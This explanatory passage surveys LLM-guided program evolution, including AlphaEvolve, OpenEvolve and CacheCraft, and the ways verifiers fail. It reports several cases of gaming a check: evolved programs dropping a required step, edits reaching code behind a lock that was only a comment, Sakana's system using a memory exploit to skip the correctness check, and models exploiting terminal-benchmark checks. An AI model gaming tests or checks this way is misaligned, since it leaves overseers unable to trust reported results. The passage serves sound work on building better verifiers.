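Some of AlphaEvolve's improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 spheres of equal size so that all touch a central sphere; the previous record was 592. In a problem posed by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered a bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. Even a small improvement like these can be verified by checking the object directly.

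For many of these problems, each program received the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Early programs made large gains from simple starting points, while later ones specialised in small adjustments. The loop therefore accumulated progress in both the programs and the objects they started from.

### Checking the engineering winners

A faster program for Google's own computers needs more than a high score, since a mistake could disrupt services or corrupt a model's training. Google DeepMind reports four engineering projects from 2025:

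| Evolved code | Evidence during the search | Check on the winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Simulator using past workloads | Recent workloads that the search had not seen, then measurements after rollout | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Rule for splitting up large matrix multiplications | Running time on Google's AI chips, for half of the collected matrix sizes | The other half of the sizes | 23% faster on average; 1% less training time for Gemini |
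| Arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | Chip area and power use | Tests of correct function and review by the chip's designers | Removed unnecessary bits |
| Code for attention, a central operation in language models | Comparison with the original on random inputs | Human experts confirmed that it is correct for all inputs | 32% faster |

In the first two projects, the choice of what to evolve ruled out the worst failures. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that other software has already found suitable for a job. The splitting rule changes how a chip divides up a multiplication, but not the mathematics. In the other two, an edit could have changed the answer, so the winning program needed a separate check for correctness. Google's later design tools independently found the same circuit simplification, so that result was less of an advance than it might seem.

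In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing its AI chips. It had also improved how Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data, so that Spanner wrote 20 percent less data to storage for the same requests.

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers on 9 July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) write that customers run the evaluation on their own computers and send back the scores, so the customers are responsible for the quality of the check. The retailer Coolblue, which used AlphaEvolve to forecast demand, scored programs on their combined accuracy over 7 and 28 days and heavily penalized forecasts that were too low, which would leave it short of stock. It reports that the forecasting error fell by more than 5 percent after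 200 iterations. The payments company Klarna says that AlphaEvolve doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after trying nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Both results are the customers' own figures, given without a description of how they tested the winning programs.

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* advises against using the tool for problems that already have exact methods, such as linear programming. It also says the starting code should already be correct, so the loop only has to improve its performance.

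### A scheduling policy from OpenEvolve

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argue that research on computer systems suits these loops because researchers can run a new algorithm and measure its performance. One of their cases concerns spot instances, which are cloud servers that cost 60 to 90 percent less than normal ones but can be taken away by the provider at any time. The aim is to save as much money as possible without ever missing a job's deadline, and every switch to a new server takes time.

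OpenEvolve started from a simple policy that uses spot instances until an interruption could cause a missed deadline. It ran for 400 iterations with four islands, which took five hours and cost less than $20. The gate rejected any policy that missed a deadline. The score was the average saving in a simulator, measured on 30 percent of the records of when servers were available.

On the full set of records, the best evolved policy met every deadline and saved 7 percent more on average than the leading published policy. This is only partly a held-out check, since the full set appears to include the records used in the search. When a job is behind schedule, the published policy takes any available spot instance, even one that will soon disappear, so it can lose much of its time to switching. The evolved policy tracks recent availability and waits for a more stable instance if there is enough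 time left.

The winning policy's parts appeared one after another. By iteration 90, the policies tracked recent availability. By iteration 180, they adjusted their safety margins to it, and the winner at iteration 389 added the option to wait. This sequence is consistent with the gradual accumulation expected from evolution, but Cheng and colleagues did not run the same language models without the archive in this case, so some of these ideas might have appeared anyway in a large enough batch of independent attempts.

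### Sampling without evolution

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made this comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They tested two simple methods:

- **Random sampling** gives the language model the same prompt every time, generates up to 2,000 programs and picks the best.
- **Conditioned sampling** generates 20 programs, then 20 more with three working programs from the previous batch in each prompt. It chooses those three at random, not by score, and starts afresh after ten batches.

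Both methods use the score only to pick the final winner, not to decide which programs shape later ones. Gideoni and colleagues compared them with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolution system, using the same prompts, the same family of models and $20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. Random sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on two problems and conditioned sampling on four, though AlphaEvolve's results probably came from larger budgets and more expert guidance.

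| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

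Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems in an earlier version of the study, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues. The drop to four in the later version shows how sensitive such comparisons can be to the set-up. The later version also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so luck could have changed several of the results.

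The way people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result on circle packing in all three runs when the prompt was full of expert advice, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. For the uncertainty inequality, every search method lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, an additional gain roughly twenty times as large. None of the loops could have made that change, because the problem definition lay outside the code they were allowed to edit.

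Results were similar in competitive programming. With 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's step-by-step search may have committed it to poor approaches early, or that it lost efficiency by editing programs instead of rewriting them.

### What the edits contributed

Pelleriti and colleagues examined the runs to find the source of the gains. Their dataset, EvoTrace, covers the 121 runs described earlier, which had short chains of parents. It contains 10,672 programs for six mathematical tasks and ten competitive programming tasks, written by five language models within four evolution systems.

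Another language model sorted each edit into one or more of nine types. Changes to numerical settings were the most common. The edits most likely to raise the score were of rarer kinds:

| Type of edit | Odds of a higher score, relative to other edits |
|---|---|
| Adding or removing an external library | 3.58 times |
| Doing the same work more efficiently | 1.61 times |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1.55 times |

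The figure for libraries is the least certain because it is based on only 104 edits, and this was the one edit type for which the model's labels agreed poorly with a human's. Changes to numerical settings, which were common, made up a larger share of the edits that set a new best score than of all edits.

Much of the other work restored code that earlier edits had deleted. In the median run, about 30 percent of the lines that the model added had been in an ancestor of the program and were later deleted. In one run, an edit changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, a later one changed it back, and the original value disappeared and returned once more within the next ten iterations. The share of such lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the figure also counts lines with different numbers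 and trivial changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies is somewhat lower. They suggest showing the model what earlier edits deleted, since a prompt with only the current program and a few examples doesn't include that information.

Since so many edits change numbers, an ordinary tuning program might make those changes more efficiently. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and tuned their settings without changing their structure. They used Bayesian optimization, a standard method that chooses each new setting based on earlier results, with 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of the 36. For 15 mathematical programs, they also compared the tuned version with the best program from the full run, and the tuned version did at least as well in 13 cases. In one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while tuning a program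 from the middle of the same run reached 0.886.

This suggests stopping the evolution loop earlier and tuning its programs separately. It doesn't show that tuning could replace the loop, because the loop wrote all the programs that the tuning started from.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had led to a new best score in a run and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs reached a median of 76 percent of the original score. They conclude that much of the gain comes from the prompt. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares total scores rather than improvements over the parent program. If the parent scored 90 and its child 100, a new program that scored 76 would be worse than the parent.

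For the competitive programming tasks, a higher score did not always mean a better program. Pelleriti and colleagues tested the winners from 30 combinations of system and problem on the private tests that the contest organisers use for final rankings. By their counts for each system, nine winners also improved on the starting program in these tests, nine did worse, and twelve showed no change. On one problem, OpenEvolve's winner gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 despite a higher public score.

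### What selection still adds

The most direct evidence that evolution helps comes from Google DeepMind, which compared AlphaEvolve with a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time and never used the archive. With the same computing budget, this version did clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and touching spheres, averaged over three runs. These are the developer's own tests and cover only two problems, but both problems are hard enough that a single attempt is unlikely to get far.

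Results from conditioned sampling also support feeding programs back into prompts. Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on more of the mathematical problems than random sampling did. It also beat AIDE, an evolution system designed for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, while random sampling beat AIDE in two. Conditioned sampling picks its examples at random from the programs that ran, so these results support using accepted programs in prompts more than they support ranking them by score. De Curtò and de Zarzà's search for mimetic operators gives similar evidence, since its language models did little better than chance until they were given measurements of earlier candidates.

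The gap is largest on the touching-spheres problem, where AlphaEvolve reached 593 and both simple methods reached 438. Evolution alone can't explain this gap, because ShinkaEvolve also evolves programs and reached only 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and better guidance, and it could pass its best arrangement of spheres from one program to the next. Gideoni and colleagues observed that language models often write out an arrangement from scratch on this problem instead of extending a known one. That would make passing on the best arrangement especially valuable.

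It is unclear how far the results for simple methods extend to larger budgets. Gideoni and colleagues expect the results to hold, citing a 2026 study of formal proof search in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But that loop used feedback from earlier attempts, so the study is better evidence against elaborate archives than against evolution itself.

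## Programs that pass because a check is missing

Random samplers and elaborate archives both select programs by what the verifier measures. People who write a verifier tend to measure what they want to improve and leave out what they take for granted. The delivery route that skips half its stops was an invented example, but in 2026 a research group reported a real one that occurred in three of its runs.

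### CacheCraft and the memory budget

When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache, which it uses to generate each new token. For a long prompt, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction rule saves memory by discarding part of the cache before the model starts to answer. The difficulty is choosing tokens the model doesn't need.

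Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe CacheCraft, which uses OpenEvolve to evolve such rules. Each candidate contains two functions. One rates the importance of every token, and the other returns the positions of the tokens to keep. The verifier applies the rule to the cache of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and gives the model questions from RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks such as finding planted facts in a long text. A candidate must load without errors and then score at least 45 on a small sample of RULER before it gets a larger sample. Its final score is

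score = 0.25 × *S*₁ + 0.75 × *S*₂

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the results on the small and the larger sample.

Neither term of the score depends on how much of the cache the candidate discarded. The researchers set that amount at 83 percent during the search and 88 percent in the final tests, but the surrounding code did not check that candidates complied. Since a model generally answers better when more of its prompt stays in the cache, a program that discards nothing gets a nearly unbeatable score.

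Poudel and colleagues ran the loop four times from the same starting rule, for 500 iterations each. Two of the runs produced winners that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, supposedly with 88 percent of the cache gone. Llama scores 95.7 with no compression. The researchers found this suspicious and recorded which tokens the two programs kept. Both kept every token, because an edit to each program had removed the selection function's final step, which cuts the list of positions down to the budget.

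The researchers added a check that the number of kept positions equals the budget, restored the missing step in both programs and tested them again:

| Eviction rule | RULER score with 88% discarded |
|---|---|
| FRC, the best rule from CacheCraft | 84.6 |
| AdaSnapKV, the best existing rule in the comparison | 70.6 |
| ChunkKV, an existing rule | 69.2 |
| Winner of one affected run, corrected | 68.2 |
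| Winner of the other affected run, corrected | 27.0 |

The two winners had looked equally good, but their rules for choosing tokens scored 41 points apart. In a program that keeps every token, the importance ratings have no effect, so changing the formula cannot change the score. Selection among that program's descendants could therefore no longer improve the rule the researchers wanted to evolve.

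FRC came from a different run, and evolution contributed little to its final form. The researchers built its starting program from a review of published methods and lessons from earlier runs. At 83 percent compression, that program scored about 91.2 before the first iteration, and the search added about 0.2 by adjusting three weights.

CacheCraft now treats an output as invalid if it has the wrong number of positions, repeated positions, or positions that don't exist, whatever its benchmark score. Requiring an exact count would wrongly reject FRC, which keeps whole chunks of 20 tokens and so rarely hits the budget exactly. For chunk-based rules, CacheCraft instead requires at least one position, no repeated or nonexistent positions, and the same number of positions for every prompt in a batch. The code that selects the chunks determines the total. A program that kept every position would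 pass these checks, so the protection depends on candidates being unable to change that code. An upper limit of the budget plus one chunk would work for both kinds of rule.

### A lock that was only a comment

For a longer experiment, Poudel and colleagues tried to restrict what the proposer could change. They used comments in the program to mark the start and end of an editable block, which contained the importance formula but not the selection function. They started three runs of 1,500 iterations, but two stalled before saving any results.

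In the third run, the best program at iteration 1073 was promising. It combined the same three measurements of attention as FRC, with different weights, although the run had started from a quite different formula. No program in the four earlier runs had used any of these measurements. It scored 90.70 on the larger sample, close to FRC's 91.2 on the full benchmark.

At iteration 1264, a program from an unrelated lineage replaced it as the best of the run, raising the score from 90.65 to 95.72 by the formula above. The new program had the same defect as the two earlier winners, because an edit had rewritten the selection function and dropped its final step. This time the edit had changed code that was supposed to be locked. Poudel and colleagues discarded the result and reported the program from iteration 1073 instead. They warn that a single completed run cannot show whether the loop would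 find such a formula again.

The lock failed because its markers were comments, which Python ignores, and OpenEvolve 0.5.1, the software running the loop, did not enforce them. Its default prompt asked the language model to improve the program but did not mention the markers. The code that applied the model's edits did not check whether the passage to replace was inside the block. Earlier in the same run, another edit had gone outside the block and cut the list of inputs available to the program from 22 to 5. The ancestors of the program at iteration 1073 had kept their locked code intact only by luck.

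A working length check would have rejected the program at iteration 1264 even without a lock. The paper contradicts itself about whether this check was enforced. One appendix lists it among the rules for the long run, while another attributes the failure to a verifier that did not enforce it. Only the second account fits the result, since the program kept everything and still scored 95.61.

Poudel and colleagues propose three changes:

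- OpenEvolve should reject any edit whose target lies outside the editable block, which would take about ten lines of code.
- The prompt should tell the model about the markers.
- The verifier should look for outputs of the wrong length and for programs that keep everything.

They have drafted a version of their set-up with the first and third changes, but none of the reported results use it, so its effect is unknown. They also recommend using a stronger reasoning model as the proposer, since it would be more likely to follow a rule that nothing enforces. That may reduce violations, but the gate still wouldn't catch them.

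AlphaEvolve marks editable code in the same way, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to verify that the code outside the editable block has not changed.

### The re-examination of GenProg

Missing checks misled researchers even before language models wrote the candidates. A 2012 paper reported that GenProg, the bug-repair system described earlier, had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches, ran the patched programs on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones.

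| | Patches | Defects with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Right output on every test input | 110 | 18 |
| Correct repair | 5 | 2 |

The other 304 patches had passed because the test scripts often did not check the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error, so a patched program could produce a completely wrong image and still pass. GenProg reported 155 patches for libtiff, and 137 of them failed when Qi and colleagues compared the outputs.

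The developers of the programming language PHP wrote their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran it using the patched version of the language, so a patch that damaged PHP could also damage the script. GenProg also read only part of the script's exit status, so it counted some crashes as passes. The 2012 paper reported repairs for 28 PHP defects, but only five had a patch that gave the right outputs.

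Most of the 110 patches that did give the right outputs were also wrong. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 had the same effect as deleting a single piece of code or making a function or program stop early. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made the failure disappear. One patch left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff instead of correcting it, reopening a security hole that let remote attackers run their own code.

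Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to see how far deletion alone would get. With the corrected test scripts, Kali found patches that passed every test for 27 defects, compared with 18 for GenProg. Kali found correct patches for three defects and GenProg for two. When patches that only remove functionality pass a check this often, passing it is little evidence that a program has been repaired.

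The researchers also reran GenProg on every defect for which it had produced a wrong patch, using the corrected scripts and new tests that exposed the known wrong patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all wrong. After the researchers added a test for each of these two defects, GenProg found no patches.

The better gate removed the false accepts, but the search could still only find programs that the proposer was able to write. GenProg only rearranges and deletes existing code, and Qi and colleagues suggest that it could not produce most of the correct repairs. The score also gave the search little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so a partial repair scored no higher than the original program.

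The first version of GenProg, which had repaired all ten programs in its 2009 trial, also had these problems. Qi and colleagues examined 11 defects from the two papers on that version and found that the patches for nine were wrong. The two correct patches were for example programs of fewer than 30 lines.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a loop for speeding up the basic operations of neural networks. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translate an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a CUDA kernel, a small program for Nvidia's graphics processors. The loop then evolves the kernel to run faster. Each prompt includes up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and the loop samples four new proposals at a time. The gate compares a kernel's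 output with PyTorch's, and the score is based on running time.

Sakana tested the system on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark. The paper reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own code for 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks and speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few operations. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's headline claim of speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times.

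Users on X soon tried the kernels. One found that Sakana's system caused a threefold slowdown, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Sakana then published a correction and an apology, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. The company thanked a reader with the username main_horse for testing the kernels. It said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", as well as other ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks.

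*KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at the Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a fault that fits this account, although it does not link the fault to Sakana. The verifier did not check whether a kernel had produced its output itself. It read the output from the same memory that held PyTorch's result, so if a kernel did nothing, the right answer was already there and the kernel appeared both correct and extremely fast.

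Sakana said it had closed many of the loopholes, and in September 2025 it published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that a newer version of the system got an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. Without the tasks that had exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. These figures show how much a few false accepts can raise an average, but not how far off the February results were, because both the system and the set of tasks had changed. The paper also introduces a test harness that runs each kernel with several input sizes and starting states and times it in more than one way.

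The kernels from the first version remained public, with the original verdicts attached. In March 2026, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compared a new system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels and had to screen the archive first. For each of 59 problems, the researchers chose the fastest kernel marked as correct that neither gamed the benchmark nor merely called PyTorch.

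### How people noticed, and what they repaired

| Case | What nobody checked | How people noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheCraft, two short runs | How many tokens the program kept | The researchers distrusted a nearly perfect score | A check on the number kept |
| CacheCraft, long run | Whether edits stayed inside the editable block, and again how many tokens the program kept | The researchers inspected a sudden new winner | A draft, not used for any reported result |
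| GenProg | The output itself in many tests, and features that the tests barely used | Another team re-examined the patches three years later | Corrected scripts and additional tests |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Whether the kernel produced the output | Users tried the kernels soon after release | A new test harness |

CacheCraft's researchers could check their results against a ceiling, since no eviction rule should do almost as well as keeping everything. Speed can be checked against a limit too. Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that an Nvidia H100 processor needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in a common low-precision format, so a kernel that appears to be faster must be skipping work. GenProg's result of 55 repairs out of 105 was impressive but plausible, so the problem could not be detected from the number alone. Qi and colleagues found it because GenProg's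 developers had published their patches and test code.

A smaller violation could have escaped notice in CacheCraft as well. ChunkKV scores 69.2 when it keeps 12 percent of the cache and 88.2 when it keeps 20 percent. A candidate that used ChunkKV's method but kept 20 percent instead of the permitted 12 would have beaten FRC, which scored 84.6 within the limit. It would have looked like a legitimate discovery because its score was still well below the ceiling of 95.7.

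The most general of these repairs is CacheCraft's length check for rules that select individual tokens. It tests a property that every correct output must have, so it catches any program that keeps too much. Restoring the missing step in the two winners corrected only those two programs. The additional GenProg tests were also narrow. Each exposed a particular wrong patch, and after the first batch was added, the search produced 13 new wrong patches. Comparing libtiff's images with the correct ones was broader because it applied to any patch. By the time Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the benchmark's maintainers had fixed the PHP crash problem, but the libtiff scripts still checked only for errors.

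### Ordinary bugs, or bugs that search finds?

One view is that these are ordinary mistakes in test code, and that calling the results "cheating" makes a programming error sound more mysterious than it is. Kowatek reports that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, looked at Sakana's code and attributed the false speed-up to a subtle error in it. The other cases also fit this view, because someone forgot to count the tokens or compare the images, and a few lines of code would have prevented the problem.

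According to Qi and colleagues, libtiff's own developers appear to have written the scripts that checked only for errors. Such weak tests can be adequate for human developers, who understand what a program is for and rarely submit a patch that ruins its output. The faults came to dominate the results because GenProg generated patches without that understanding, and 137 wrong patches passed the same scripts.

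Part of the difference is the number of attempts. Suppose one proposed edit in a thousand exploits a gap in the verifier. A programmer who makes ten edits has about a 1 percent chance of making such an edit. A loop that tries 500 has a 39 percent chance, and one that tries 1,500 has a 78 percent chance. Selection makes the effect larger because the loop keeps damaging edits that raise the score. In CacheCraft, the winning programs of three separate runs had all lost the same step, which would be unlikely if the loop had not been selecting for its absence.

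Programs can also pass because of a missing check when the search is random rather than evolutionary. RSRepair, another repair system, used random search with GenProg's test code. Qi and colleagues analysed 120 of its patches and found that 44 gave the right outputs on the test inputs and only four were correct. A capable model doesn't always need many rounds of feedback to exploit a check. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents that work in a computer terminal. Leading models could exploit the checks in 323 of them (16 percent) when given only the task description.

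That audit also gives some idea of how common such gaps are, which the individual cases cannot do. People write about loops that went wrong in interesting ways, and nobody counts the loops whose verifiers have gaps that no candidate found. Even in CacheCraft, two of the four short runs did not exploit the missing check.

Fixing a fault in the checks should be enough only if the fault is an isolated mistake. GenProg's search found new wrong patches after the first correction. Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits keep appearing in KernelBench after it patches the known ones, and that they are often harder to detect. It recommends that people carefully inspect any high-scoring program, even one that has passed every automatic check.

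## Why repeated selection inflates scores

Scores can be too high even when every check measures what it should, because a loop tries many candidates and keeps the ones with the best results. Adding a length check or correcting a test script closes only one gap and doesn't remove this effect. Random error raises some candidates' scores, and the loop is more likely to keep those candidates. If good candidates are rare, most of the accepted ones can be bad even when the gate makes few mistakes. A loop that runs the same tests for hundreds of rounds can also gradually fit its programs to those tests.

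### False accepts on hard problems

Let *p* be the share of candidates that are good. Let *a* be the false-accept rate, the share of bad candidates that the gate lets through, and *b* the false-reject rate, the share of good ones it turns away. The good share of the accepted candidates is then

*p*(1 − *b*) / (*p*(1 − *b*) + *a*(1 − *p*))

Suppose 1 percent of candidates are good, and the gate accepts 2 percent of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. Out of 10,000 candidates, all 100 good ones pass, but so do 198 of the 9,900 bad ones. About 34 percent of the 298 accepted candidates are good.

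The same gate is worth much more on an easier problem:

| Good candidates before the gate | Good candidates among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The gate multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by (1 − *b*)/*a*, which is 50 here. Even odds become 50 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 50 to 999. People tend to run long loops on problems that the proposer rarely solves, where an accepted candidate is least likely to be good. When *p* is 1 percent, the false-accept rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.11 percent for 90 percent of accepted candidates to be good.

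More attempts do not raise this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success for a system that draws *N* independent candidates and returns a random one from those that pass. It equals the good share of accepted candidates times the chance that at least one candidate passes. For the gate above, with *p* at 1 percent:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one candidate is good | Chance that the returned one is good |
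|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 34% |

An evolution loop usually returns the highest-scoring candidate, so with many attempts, its success depends on the share of good candidates among those with the very highest scores. That share can be higher or lower than average. When Iyengar picked answers to a set of mathematics problems by a combined score from several automatic judges, 86 to 93 percent were right, compared with about 81 percent when language-model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the combined score did worse than a single judge. In the sorting example, the broken program had the highest score of those accepted.

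### More attempts with the same tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. It used the original tests as the gate and a much larger set of tests as the held-out check. Among programs that passed the gate, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

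A simple model in the paper, based on results for Llama 3.1 8B, helps explain why. In it, 58 percent of tasks are easy, with an 87 percent chance of a correct program per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13 percent chance. The gate accepts a quarter of wrong programs. By the formula above, 96 percent of accepted programs are correct on easy tasks but only 37 percent on hard ones.

Each rejection also raises the probability that the task is hard, from 42 percent at the start to 83 percent after one rejection and 97 percent after two. By then, the next attempt is more likely to produce a false accept than a correct program. In their experiments, Stroebl and colleagues found that if the penalty for a wrong program is four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Much of the effect came from tasks with particularly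 weak tests, so improving those tests would help more than changing the number of attempts.

The false-accept rate also depends on the proposer. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models produce more false accepts among their passing programs, because weaker models write far more wrong programs. If the strong model were right 90 percent of the time and the weak one 10 percent, about 97 percent of the strong model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 88 percent of the weak one's. Anyone who upgrades the proposer therefore needs to measure the gate's error rate again.

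Running a fallible check several times helps only if its mistakes vary. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The ratio of the first rate to the second, (1 − *b*)/*a*, fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

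### Picking the luckiest score

Suppose every candidate is equally good and the scores differ only by random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 scores is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above it, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2.

Selection can inflate scores a lot when the test set is small. A program with a 50 percent chance of solving each problem will score 50 percent on average over 25 problems, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of 100 such programs will score about 75 percent.

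*Feedback Over Form* (2026) shows the effect in an evolutionary search for ways to combine small language models into systems that write code. The search scored each system once, on 25 problems per generation, so one lucky answer was worth four points. When the researchers repeated the main tests and averaged five runs, the scores fell by 5 to 7 percent. The system that did best in the repeated tests did not come from the run with the highest score during the search.

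*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the term *winner's curse* for the gap between the winner's score and the performance of the same search procedure on fresh data. Repeating a test removes only some of this gap. If a program behaves differently from run to run, averaging several runs gives a more reliable score. But a program that always gives the same answers and happens to suit these 25 problems will get the same high score every time, and only testing it on new problems will show that the score was due to luck.

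An incumbent that scored well by luck also blocks better candidates. Suppose a program that truly solves half of all problems becomes the incumbent with a score of 19 out of 25. A candidate that truly solves 60 percent has about a 3 percent chance of scoring the 20 or more it needs to replace the incumbent. Unless the loop measures the incumbent again, later candidates will face the same inflated standard.

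Selection still works when candidates differ in quality, but the winner's lead overstates the real difference. If true quality and random error both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, about half of the winner's lead is real. If the standard deviation of quality is a third of that of the error, about a tenth is real. Candidates often become more alike as a search approaches the limit of what is possible, so late improvements are less trustworthy than early ones.

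### Goodhart's law

A common version of Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistics used to control policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. Each has a counterpart in an evolution loop:

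| Form | How the score and the goal separate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for favourable error | The best of 100 equally good programs |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds | STOKE's estimate of running time, which is poor for code with unusually high or low parallelism |
| Causal | A change affects the score without affecting the goal | A new random seed that happens to improve the result in autoresearch |
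| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the score | A proposer that deliberately writes programs for the tests |

Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional form "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest to beat. Both views are reasonable, because someone who knows how large the errors usually are can lower the winner's score to a realistic estimate, but needs more data to tell how lucky this particular winner was. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relation can change abruptly in cases nobody has seen before.

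The harm from selection depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, selection does little harm. If very large errors are much more common than very large real gains, a higher score can mean a worse result among the top scores.

Repeated selection can inflate speed-up scores. If correctly timed programs run between 0.8 and 1.5 times as fast as the original, a single candidate that exploits a timing fault to appear 50 times as fast will easily outscore them. The fraction of tests passed is safer in this respect because it cannot exceed 1.

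The adversarial form requires a proposer that can plan how to manipulate the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied models trained against an imperfect automatic judge, did not cover this form because its models were too weak, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

### How reused tests lose their value

A loop usually runs the same tests on every candidate. If the candidates were fixed in advance, this would inflate scores by only a limited amount, since even the best of 1,000 would gain only about 3.2 standard deviations from luck. But in a loop, each new candidate depends on earlier results, so one program can accumulate many small gains from luck.

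Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. No method can predict such labels correctly more than half the time. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier.

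The classifier appeared to be more than 63 percent accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50 percent. The luckiest single attribute would have looked only about 2 percentage points better than chance. Using the held-out examples to choose attributes had turned them into a second training set.

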